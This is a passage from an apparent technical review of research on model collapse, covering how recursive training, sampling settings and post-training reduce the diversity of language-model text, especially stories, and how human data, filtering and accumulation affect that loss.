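The formula for drift assumes that a model writes each story independently of the others. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that a common way of running language models can break this assumption and cause a large loss of diversity within three generations.

They studied models with one to four billion parameters, which continued the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 of these continuations. They generated the texts with vLLM, a program that runs a model on many prompts at once.

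At each position in a text, vLLM assigns a random number to every possible token and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. For a single text, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. But if every prompt in a batch has the same seed, vLLM uses the same random numbers for all of them at each position. A token that gets a very small random number can then be picked in many unrelated texts. In one batch of 800, the word "in" appeared at the same position in 262 texts, when about 5 were expected.

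The next model learns from these texts and becomes more likely to use the same tokens. If its batch has the same seed as the last one, the random numbers favour those tokens again, and they win even more often. This table gives the share of distinct four-word sequences after three generations for the model StableLM-2-1.6B:

| | Same seeds in every generation | New seeds in every generation |
|---|---|---|
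| One seed for all texts | 0.152 | 0.955 |
| A separate seed for each text | 0.998 | 0.999 |

All four versions started at 0.98 or higher. The rapid loss occurred only when the seed was both shared across texts and reused across generations. In that chain, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts from the base model, then in 16, then in 577, and finally in all 800.

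Liu and Han calculate that, for a rare token at a given position, sharing random numbers across texts increases the variance of the random change in the token's share about a thousandfold compared with 2,100 independent texts. In the drift formula, this is like training on about two texts instead of 2,100. The direction of the change varies if the shared seed is new each time, but stays the same if the seed is reused.

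The loss also persisted in the models themselves. When the researchers gave each text its own seed but used the third-generation model from the collapsed chain, the share of distinct sequences recovered to 0.82. Yet the phrase that had filled every earlier text still appeared in 46 percent of the new ones.

With separate seeds from the start, all seven models that had collapsed under the reused seed kept scores of at least 0.98. But by the third generation, 93 percent of the texts from one model, Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of symbols. Its score stayed close to 1 because the nonsense rarely repeated.

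Rapid collapse in earlier experiments may therefore be partly due to the software settings. Liu and Han found that the code for *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) used seeds in the same way. In one released dataset from that study, three quarters of the entries were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. This shows that the duplicates reached the training data, but not how much they affected the study's conclusions. Liu and Han didn't check other published cases of rapid collapse.

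Reusing a shared seed can't explain the original result from Shumailov and colleagues if they used standard beam search, which doesn't use random numbers. It probably doesn't explain the decline in Guo and colleagues' stories either. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and Liu and Han found that reusing a shared seed at that temperature made almost no difference in two models over six generations.

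Both models still lost diversity slowly at a temperature of 0.7, even with separate seeds. For StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.991 to 0.916 over six generations. At a temperature of 1, it stayed at 0.999 over five generations. Each figure comes from a single chain, but the chains differ in little besides temperature. They therefore provide more direct evidence that low-temperature sampling can reduce diversity over repeated training than the comparison between stories and news summaries does.

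## Tests of iterated-learning theory in language models

If training a model on an earlier model's text is a form of iterated learning, research on how people pass on language might help explain and prevent model collapse. Smith, Kirby, Guo and Griffiths (2024) proposed this in a one-page letter to *Nature*, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*, two months after the journal published Shumailov and colleagues' paper. Kirby and Griffiths had done much of the earlier research on human learners.

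The proposal is appealing because human languages have passed through many generations of learners without shrinking to a handful of words, and the artificial languages in the human experiments stayed expressive when participants had to make themselves understood. If language models behave similarly, a training loop may need some counterpart to communication.

### Chains inside the prompt

A language model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). Each answer can then supply the examples for the next prompt, which creates a chain of learners without changing the model's weights.

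Zhu and Griffiths used such chains to estimate the prior assumptions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made a prediction for a man of that age. If GPT-4 draws its answers from a Bayesian posterior, the theorem about samplers applies, and the predictions should eventually follow the model's prior for lifespans. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1.

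The starting values soon stopped mattering. Estimates of lifespans settled after about two steps, and estimates of films' box-office takings, the slowest to settle, took about eleven. GPT-4's most common answers matched those from earlier chains of people, although the full distributions sometimes differed. For example, GPT-4 gave more realistic answers for how long Egyptian pharaohs reigned, which people overestimate because they apply modern expectations about lifespans.

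Agreement with people doesn't prove that the chains found GPT-4's own prior. Zhu and Griffiths ran a stricter check by testing whether the prior predicts judgements GPT-4 makes outside the chains, using a task about how strongly a protein affects a gene. A Bayesian model predicted these judgements only slightly better with the prior from the chains than with a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch the gene on, the correlations with GPT-4's judgements were 0.86 and 0.85. For proteins that switch it off, they were 0.79 and 0.72.

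Another task bears more directly on diversity. GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads in another 100. That estimate set the bias of the coin for the next ten flips. The coins started with a 30, 50 or 70 percent chance of heads, and by the end most landed on one side almost every time. This resembles the human chains in which one of two competing words took over, and in the Beta model it corresponds to a $\gamma$ below 1.

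But plain copying would look much the same after 12 steps. With ten flips per step, a learner who repeats the observed proportion loses a tenth of the expected diversity to drift at each step, or about 70 percent over the whole chain. A better test would be whether coins that reach 0 or 100 percent ever leave those values, since some do under a prior with even a small positive $\gamma$ and none do under pure copying.

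In either case, as Zhu and Griffiths point out, the chain can't cause model collapse, because GPT-4 itself doesn't change.

### When the most probable rule takes over

Zhu and Griffiths treat the model as a sampler. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, treat it as a maximiser, and their theory predicts a much greater loss of diversity. In each generation, an agent first learns from its predecessor's examples $d_{t-1}$. It then uses what it has learned to perform a task, which rules out any hypothesis that doesn't work. Finally, it adopts the most probable hypothesis that remains,

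$$h_t=\underset{h\in H_{\text{eff}}}{\arg\max}\;P(h\mid d_{t-1}),$$

and writes examples for the next agent. $H_{\text{eff}}$ is the set of hypotheses that work. Ren and colleagues argue that after enough generations the agents hold a single hypothesis, one at a peak of the prior within that set.

Suppose a model's prior is 0.40 for stories that end in a reunion, 0.38 for stories that end in a sacrifice and 0.22 for stories that make no sense. A task that requires the story to make sense removes the last kind. The theory then predicts that reunions replace sacrifices, which reduces diversity even though the two endings have almost equal priors and both make good stories.

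Ren and colleagues recognise this danger. They compare the loss of a good but slightly less likely option to model collapse, and suggest stopping the process early or adding examples of the missing kind by hand. They also note that the same process can make a model more reliable if the favoured hypothesis is correct.

However, the prediction of a single winner depends on an idealisation. The proof compares iterated learning to expectation–maximisation, a fitting procedure that averages over the data a hypothesis might produce. Real learners see particular samples, which can make them keep switching between hypotheses. In the earlier example with two endings, maximisers who heard remarks that were right 90 percent of the time settled at an even split, although their prior favoured happy endings.

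Ren and colleagues tested the theory with a puzzle in which certain objects switch on a light. A model sees three examples, writes down a rule (such as "object A turns the light on and object B doesn't"), and invents new examples that fit it. The next model infers its own rule from those examples. The researchers report that experiments with several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, supported their predictions. But a rule about a light is far simpler than whatever determines the plot of a story, and the experiment doesn't establish whether models writing fiction act more like samplers or maximisers.

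### Artificial languages among AI agents

Communication kept human languages expressive, so Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, had language models communicate too. Their agents ran on Meta's Llama 3 70B and used made-up words for 27 pictures, which were described to them in text and covered every combination of three shapes, three colours and three quantities. Two agents learned words for 15 of the pictures from a list in the prompt, then played the same kind of naming game as the pairs of people in the earlier experiment. Finally, each agent named all 27 pictures.

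The words started as random strings of syllables. As the agents played, similar pictures came to have similar words. In the most structured language, "ginupepi" meant two objects of the second shape, where "ginu" gave the shape and "pepi" the quantity. The word was the same whether the objects were orange, blue or green.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then passed words from one pair of agents to the next in six chains of eight generations. After one generation, agents reproduced the words much more accurately, but the average number of distinct words for the 27 pictures fell from about 19 to 14 over the chain. The words also became longer, and the agents understood each other no better than in the first generation. Accurate copying thus occurred alongside a loss of diversity, as it had in the human chains without communication.

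This is a problem for the simplest version of the proposal in the *Nature* letter, because these agents did have to communicate. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest two explanations. The pressure to communicate may have been too weak, because failing to name a picture successfully had no consequence for the agents except that the next prompt recorded it. The agents also always chose the most probable next token, so a word that had already been used twice could become more likely to be used again. The experiment had only six chains, and the fall in distinct words was only just statistically significant ($p$ = 0.046).

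All three sets of experiments are early tests on models from 2024 or before. None of them retrained a model.

### From prompts to retraining

Earlier simulations with small networks showed that a learning preference can grow when each generation does learn afresh. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes simulations by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which ten simple networks per generation learned the meanings of quantifiers, words such as "some" or "at least three". "At least three" is monotone, meaning that once true of a group, it stays true when the group grows, whereas "an even number of" can become false. The networks learned monotone meanings more easily, and over 300 generations such meanings emerged from random ones.

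But the growth of a preference and the loss of diversity may be different processes. Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Amplification* that GPT-2's continuations of political sentences leaned further to the right with each round of retraining. The lean kept growing even when they used methods that reduced model collapse, and the two effects were associated with different sets of neurons. A test of iterated-learning theory therefore has to measure which material disappears as well as which preference grows.

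### Ten generations of LLaMA and Mistral

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran the most detailed test so far on large models. They build on the argument of the *Nature* letter, although they mistakenly credit it to Shumailov. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two 2023 models with about seven billion parameters each.

The first training set consisted of 50,000 passages of 100 to 300 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. In every later generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of 50-token prompts at a temperature of 0.8. At each position, it sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on this text. Every learner therefore had the same prior, as the theorem requires, and only the text passed from one generation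 to the next. The researchers ran each condition five times, for ten generations each.

They derived five predictions from research on cultural evolution and report that all five held. These are the results for LLaMA-2 in English:

| Prediction | Result after ten generations |
|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear before common ones | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its entropy, the commonest 88% |
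| Irregular forms become regular | Irregular verb forms fell by 42.7% |
| Constructions that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | The former lasted 4.2 generations on average, the latter 8.7 |
| Compositionality rises, then falls | 0.41 at the start, 0.47 in generation 3, 0.31 in generation 10 |
| Word frequencies narrow | The Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

The constructions were 50 sentence patterns that a parser could recognise. A construction "lasted" until its entropy dropped below half the original value. The least durable was quotative inversion, as in "'Come in,' said the fox", which lasted two generations. Simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted to the end. The results for Mistral were similar overall, with mostly slightly smaller changes.

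### What sampling would do without a learning preference

Drift alone can't explain the loss of rare constructions, because with 50,000 independent passages it would lower the expected $H$ by only 0.02 percent over ten generations. But low-temperature sampling also removes rare material first, even without a learning preference. If one construction is ten times as common as another and a temperature of 0.8 acts directly on their shares, the ratio grows from 10 to about 18 after one generation and 90 after three.

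After ten generations, the entropy of the constructions was lower at lower sampling temperatures, falling from 3.52 bits at a temperature of 1 to 3.14 at 0.8 and 2.61 at 0.5. Guo, Wu and Yiu interpret a low temperature as a tighter bottleneck. In the theory, however, a tighter bottleneck means a smaller training set, which only changes how quickly a chain of samplers reaches the prior, while a lower temperature changes the distribution it converges to.

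They argue that the exact shape of the loss distinguishes iterated learning from other explanations. The relation between frequency and loss closely matched a curve from published data on people ($R^2$ = 0.94). This match is suggestive, but the people did not perform the same task, and a fair comparison would also test how well the curve predicted by low-temperature sampling fits the results.

The order in which kinds of construction disappeared has a similar weakness. A construction's frequency correlated at 0.73 with how long it lasted, so rhetorical questions may have gone early because they were rare, not because they depend on context. Ordinary collapse predicts unequal damage if some kinds of construction are rarer than others, though Guo, Wu and Yiu say it predicts equal damage to every kind. To rule out frequency as the cause, they would need to compare constructions that are equally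 common.

Irregular verbs are better evidence of a learning preference than the order in which constructions disappear, because they separate learning from sampling more clearly. The models began to write "wringed" instead of "wrung" by generation 3, and "goed" had appeared by generation 10. Drift can only remove existing forms, and low-temperature sampling favours the more common form, "wrung", so something in the learning must have favoured the regular ending. The share of regular forms also rose in German, from 0.48 to 0.70, and in Turkish, from 0.71 to 0.91. Guo, Wu and Yiu count this result only as confirmation, because other theories also predict that networks prefer simple rules.

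The result is also surprising because each generation starts from a base model that has seen "went" many times, so the 50,000 passages have to outweigh that earlier training. The size of the effect is unclear. The share of regular forms in English rose from 0.62 to 0.87, so the remaining share fell by about two thirds, not 42.7 percent. The two figures must measure different things.

The five separate runs also became more alike. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between their distributions, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. Convergence to a shared prior predicts this, whereas drift should move independent lineages apart. However, the shared sampling settings could also have pushed the runs in the same direction.

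### The rise and fall of compositionality

Guo, Wu and Yiu consider only one prediction unique to iterated learning, the temporary rise in compositionality. They measured whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical structures, as "The fox gave a coin to the owl" and "The girl gave a letter to her brother" do. For pairs of sentences, they calculated a distance in meaning and a distance in form, and then the rank correlation between the two. In a separate test, the models translated sentences into logical formulas, and their accuracy also rose and then fell, from 0.34 to 0.39 and then to 0.21.

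They argue that repeated learning first makes language more systematic, because systematic language is easier to learn. If the learners have no need to communicate, the same process then oversimplifies the language until it becomes degenerate. Ordinary collapse, by contrast, should make language worse from the start.

A simpler explanation for the rise is that a model that samples conservatively leaves out many of the typing errors, fragments and odd sentences found in human text. Its output would then look more systematic even if the model had no bias toward systematic text. To rule this out, the researchers ran chains that started from 50,000 artificial passages, generated by a formal grammar with no irregularities. Compositionality began at 0.52, reached 0.54 in generation 3 and then fell to 0.33.

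The case against the simpler explanation therefore depends entirely on a rise of 0.02. With the ordinary starting text, final scores across the five runs varied by 0.04, from 0.29 to 0.33. The researchers acknowledge that, with so few runs, their nominal 95 percent confidence intervals contain the true value only about 81 to 83 percent of the time. The later fall is far too large to be due to chance, but every theory of collapse predicts a fall. Mistral's score also rose slightly from the artificial text's, to 0.53, before falling to 0.34.

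Iterated-learning theory also doesn't give a single prediction here. Ren and colleagues' analysis predicts that a preference grows steadily, with no reversal. Guo, Wu and Yiu suggest that retraining the weights can reorganise a model's language in ways that prompting can't, but they have not derived the rise and fall mathematically.

Their data do show that structure and diversity can move in opposite directions. Over the first three generations, compositionality rose while the number of different words in use fell by 18 percent. Measuring only how orderly the language was would not have revealed this early loss of vocabulary.

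### Keeping the passages another model can use

To imitate communication, the researchers had a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, score every passage. The scores were based on whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. The researchers put the highest-scoring 70 percent into the next training set, or a random 70 percent in a control condition.

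| LLaMA-2 after ten generations | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality (0.41 at the start) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on logical formulas (0.34 at the start) | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Entropy of constructions, in bits | 3.14 | 3.21 | 4.28 |
| Share of regular forms (0.62 at the start) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The quality filter made a large difference and the random filter made no detectable difference, which shows that it mattered which passages the next model learned from. Guo, Wu and Yiu had also predicted that random filtering would slow the collapse somewhat. It didn't, so the claim that every prediction succeeded is a little too strong.

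It is less clear that the filter worked because it imitated communication. When people in the human experiments used one word for two pictures, their partner could pick the wrong one. The larger model never has to act on a passage, and the model that wrote the passage gets no feedback when it fails. The filter's judgements also come from a stronger model with its own training, so they bring in knowledge from outside the chain. That knowledge could preserve structure whether or not the filter imitates communication. Replacing the judge with Flan-T5-XL, from a different family of models, gave almost the same compositionality, 0.47, but that judge also brings in outside knowledge. A useful control would have an equally capable model select passages for something irrelevant to communication, such as a formal tone.

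The filter may also delay the decline instead of preventing it. With filtering, compositionality peaked at 0.51 in generation 5 and fell to 0.48 by generation 10, and the vocabulary still shrank by a fifth.

### Does a falling Zipf exponent show narrowing?

Zipf's law describes how word frequency depends on rank. If $r$ is a word's place in the list from most to least common, its frequency is roughly

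$$f(r)\propto r^{-\alpha}.$$

The tenth most common word is 8.5 percent as frequent as the most common one when the exponent $\alpha$ is 1.07, and 15 percent as frequent when $\alpha$ is 0.82. A lower exponent therefore means more even word use, which on its own is a sign of greater diversity, but Guo, Wu and Yiu interpret a lower exponent as narrowing.

The vocabulary did narrow, from 28,412 different words to 14,209, and that is evidence of lost diversity. But if the fitted curves held exactly for every word, the smaller vocabulary and the changed exponent would together lower the chance that two randomly drawn words are the same from about 2.5 percent to 0.3 percent. $H$ would then rise from 0.975 to 0.997, even though half the vocabulary had gone. Real word frequencies don't follow the curve exactly, especially for the most common words, but the calculation shows that the exponent isn't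 evidence of lost diversity.

The direction of the change is also puzzling. Cutting off the rarest words wouldn't change the slope of the rest of the curve. Low-temperature sampling would make the curve steeper if it acted directly on word frequencies, yet the exponent was lowest, at 0.74, in the chains with the lowest temperature. Temperature instead acts on the choice of each word in its context, which may account for some of the discrepancy, but Guo, Wu and Yiu don't explain why the curve should flatten.

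None of their measures covers plots, characters or endings. The passages come from a mixed collection and are at most a few paragraphs long. The researchers don't say whether the prompts for later generations came from human text, which would keep introducing new subjects. The quality filter also scores each passage separately, so it would give a clear, consistent story about a lost key the same high score however many other stories about lost keys were in the training set.

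## How alike a single model's stories are before any recursion

If a chain of learners moves toward its prior, the variety left at the end depends on how varied the prior is. A rough way to estimate this for stories is to ask a model for many of them, without any retelling or retraining, and see how much they differ. Recent experiments of this kind show that instruction-tuned models produce a narrow range of stories.

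### Which of two stories is closer

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write short stories in response to each other's prompts. For each of 44 prompts, they took two human stories and two stories from each model. The two human stories appeared within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have reacted to the other's story.

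Judges read a reference story and two other stories from the same prompt, then chose the one with the more similar narrative. People judged 100 of these sets, with two judges for each, and agreed 86 percent of the time. Three of the comparisons show the pattern:

| Author of the reference story | The two candidates | Judges' usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The same model, a person | The same model (100% of 7 sets) |
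| A model | A different model, a person | The different model (91% of 28 sets) |
| A person | A model, another person | The model (73% of 11 sets) |

These are small samples, so the researchers also automated the judgements. GPT-5 extracted the themes, actions and outcome of each story, and an embedding model compared them. This method matched the human judges 82 percent of the time. Across 53,240 sets, for most models, a story was closer to the same model's other story in 80 to 90 percent of comparisons. For human stories, the figure was 31 percent, well below the 50 percent expected by chance.

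It may seem odd that a human story usually resembles a model's story more than another person's. A little geometry explains it. Treat each story as a point, and let $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_M^2$ be the average squared distances of human and model stories from the centres of their own groups. If the centres are a distance $d$ apart, the average squared distance is $2\sigma_P^2$ between two human stories and $\sigma_P^2+\sigma_M^2+d^2$ between a human story and a model's. The model's story is therefore closer on average whenever

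$$\sigma_M^2+d^2<\sigma_P^2.$$

This happens when model stories form a tight cluster near the middle of a wide human range. D K and Hatzel similarly interpret their results as convergence on a generic "mean" narrative. The effect was strongest with four frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5). With these models, a human story was closer to the other human story in just 7 percent of GPT-5's most confident judgements.

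Different models' stories were also closer to each other than to human ones, so the result doesn't depend on comparing one model with many human authors. This matters because two stories by one person might also be alike. A more serious limitation is that choosing the closer story doesn't measure how much closer it is, so the choices might hardly change if every model became somewhat more varied.

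### Where in training the variety disappears

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, preference tuning trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a program verifies as correct. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 32B, whose developers publish a version from each stage. Each version continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, cut off at four points, and the researchers compared the continuations with the original endings.

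They measured how unevenly a story moves between topics, since human writers tend to dwell on one subject and then jump to another. They also measured how much writing style varied, both across different stories and among five continuations of the same opening:

| Measure | Human | Base | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
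| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style for one opening (base = 1) | Not applicable | 1 | 0.83 | About 0.4 | About 0.4 |

Style variation across stories fell most with supervised fine-tuning, but a change in the prompt may explain part of that drop. The base model received only the story's opening, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. The prompt format stayed the same from supervised to preference tuning, and style variation still fell by about 40 percent across stories and by half for a single opening. Reinforcement learning made little further difference.

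About 20 percent of sentences in the human endings contained conflict, compared with 47 percent in the base model's and 7.5 percent in the final model's. The base model was more dramatic than the human writers and six times as varied in style, so not all of its extra diversity was desirable. The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whether it continued a *New Yorker* story or an amateur one. None of these measures counts plots, and the first measures variation within a story, which could fall even if the stories still differed from one another.

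The stage at which diversity falls depends on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two 7-billion-parameter relatives of the same model that went through the same three stages with different data. Averaged over 15 tasks, the changes in embedding diversity, as percentages of the base model's, were:

| Version | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement | Remaining |
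|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The supervised data for Think came from two other models, while the data for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Training on a few models' outputs can therefore remove much of a model's diversity in a single round. Instruct was built on the supervised version of Think, and its broader data restored some of the diversity that Think had lost.

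On story prompts, 16 samples from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, while 16 from either final model contained about 2.6. A language model that judged the stories preferred the final models' in more than 97 percent of comparisons with the base model's. A word-based measure would not have shown this loss of diversity. For Think, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

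### Why preference tuning favours typical answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators who compare answers systematically favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and attribute part of the narrowing to it.

A short calculation shows how a mild bias can have a large effect. Preference tuning usually combines a reward $r(y)$ for each answer $y$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. As Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the best model under these terms is

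$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reward is the answer's quality $q(y)$ plus a bonus $\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$ for being the sort of thing the starting model would write anyway. Then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

For answers of equal quality, this is the same as lowering the temperature to $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If a happy and a sad ending are equally good and start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the happy ending's probability rises to 0.69 when $\alpha=\beta$ and to 0.88 when $\alpha=4\beta$. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove the bias, because it is in the judgements.

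Typicality can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of the material the models use most is rare in human writing. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using simple requests such as "Write a story". Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 such words appeared in 88 percent of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of recent novels.

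The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after the base stage contained any of the 11 words. At least one of the words appeared in 3 percent of stories in the supervised data, 8 percent in the preference data and 11 percent in the reinforcement-learning data. The researchers suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, but they haven't tested this. Whatever the cause, a theme can take over without being common in the original data, although a rare theme seldom would under drift alone.

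### Different companies, similar stories

The lighthouses appeared in stories from all four developers' models, so using models from several companies doesn't guarantee variety. *Narrative Flattening* describes a similar finding from *Echoes in AI* (2025), that different instruction-tuned models independently reuse the same plot moves. In the opening example of *Echoes in AI*, GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations of a short story by Franz Kafka, and a bakery recurs across them.

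Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 open-ended requests, many of them for creative writing, to more than 70 models and described 25 of the models in detail. Responses from the same model had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

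Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity in these figures comes from answering the same request. They compared responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported 61 percent for all pairs under one sampling method. Some convergence remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

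Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody asked people to answer the same requests. People might often choose a river as a metaphor for time too, since it is an old human metaphor. Jiang and colleagues state in their revised paper that unrelated responses are not a matched baseline. In D K and Hatzel's experiment, people and models answered the same story prompts, so it is stronger evidence that models' stories are unusually alike than the raw similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind*.

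### How much variety can return

D K and Hatzel tried two common ways to make a model's stories more varied. In the first, the models took turns writing, and each received all the earlier stories with an instruction to make the next one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but model stories still resembled each other far more than they resembled human ones. In the second, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 made a clear difference only for a version that hadn't yet been preference-tuned. Temperatures above 1 could still have an effect, since a temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, but they also tend to produce incoherent text.

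Other prompts have worked better for writing shorter than a full story. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors in the voice of a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the classifiable answers. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers along with their probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this no better than asking for all the answers at once. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) used it successfully to vary characters' names. The probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name, which is essentially $1-H$ for names, averaged 7.3 percent across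 the paper's models. Asking for five sets of names and choosing among them by the stated probabilities cut that probability by 89 percent. Keeping a running count and rejecting overused names reduced it to 0.4 percent.

Banning each model's 20 favourite names worked less well because new favourites, such as Gemma's "Hemlock", replaced them. A recursive-training study that tracked only the original favourites could mistake this replacement for a gain in diversity. Varied names also don't imply varied plots, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues don't claim they do.

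The strongest evidence that a model can regain story variety comes from further training. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained a base model on fiction, then added back 60 percent of the weight changes that had turned the original base model into an instruction-following one. They then used reinforcement learning to reward sets of ten stories that differed in genre, tone, style and names, if the stories met a quality threshold. The average embedding distance between stories rose from 42 to 76 percent of the human level for Llama-3.1-8B and from 42 to 60 percent for Gemma-2-9B.

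The reward didn't include embedding distance, so the gain isn't simply a result of training on the measure used for testing. When the researchers rewarded that distance directly, it rose to about the same level, but tone and style were much less varied than with the original reward. People rated the new method's stories as more diverse than those from two rival methods, and of equal or better quality. However, they didn't rate stories from the original model or from humans, and both models are small.

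Skobelev and colleagues show more generally that ordinary fine-tuning on human data doesn't have to narrow a model. They fine-tuned four small models on survey answers and on people's solutions to programming problems. With enough data, diversity approached the human level in both tasks, whether a model had started out too uniform or too varied. Their theory gives a reason. If $C$ is the probability that two answers match, $p$ the distribution of the training data and $q$ the model's, then

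$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D(p\,\|\,q)},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A model that fits its data closely must be about as diverse as the data. The training data could equally well be an earlier model's stories, in which case a close fit would preserve their low diversity without reducing it much further. The guarantee is weak for whole stories, because small errors add up. An average divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over 500 tokens, and the bound is then above 2, although probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

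### Why later generations need a generation-one baseline

Suppose $H$ is 0.95 for a set of human stories, 0.60 for the first model's stories and 0.57 for the tenth's. Of the total loss of 0.38, 0.35 occurred before any model had learned from another model in the loop, and only 0.03 came from the later rounds. Someone who compared only the human stories with the tenth model's might attribute the whole loss to recursive training.

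The split has to be calculated separately for each measure, because it differed between word sequences and syntax in the six-generation experiment with Reddit stories. The first model and the later ones also need to generate the same number of stories, from the same prompts and with the same sampling settings. Otherwise, a change in temperature between generations could be mistaken for an effect of training.

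Comparing later generations only with the first can also mislead. In Karouzos and colleagues' Think model, preference tuning removed little diversity, apparently because supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of it. Likewise, a training loop that starts from a very uniform model may show little further decline, but that wouldn't prove recursive training is harmless. If the loop starts from a base model whose style varies six times as much as human writing, an early fall in diversity may bring its stories closer to human ones. We need a human baseline to tell these cases apart.

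A one-step narrowing can also become recursive if developers repeat its cause. In the preference-tuning example above, with $\alpha=\beta$, each round of tuning has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If every new model learns its predecessor's proportions exactly and is then tuned the same way, the happy ending's share keeps rising, as it did with repeated low-temperature sampling, but if only the first model is tuned, the share stays at 69 percent. The first model's stories are identical in both cases, so only later generations can show whether the narrowing compounds.

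## What human data, selection and multiple models do to the loss

Most of the training loops described so far discard the old training data after every generation and add no new human writing. Developers usually keep old corpora, collect new ones, filter them, and pick up text from many companies' models. Each of these practices changes how much diversity a training loop loses.

### Keeping the old stories

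Researchers say that a loop replaces data if each model trains only on its predecessor's output, and accumulates data if each model trains on the original human data and everything generated since. According to *Position*, a review by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that a model's average error on human data keeps growing when data is replaced but not when it accumulates. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved the same for simple statistical models. The problem with random seeds in that paper's code could affect its experiments, but not its proofs.

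The example with story themes shows why accumulation helps. Suppose the pool starts with $n$ human stories, and each model adds $n$ exact copies of stories drawn at random from the pool. By the time the pool contains $k$ batches, the newest batch makes up only $1/k$ of it, so chance variation in that batch has less effect. The expected diversity is

$$E[H_k\mid H_{k-1}]=\left(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\right)H_{k-1},$$

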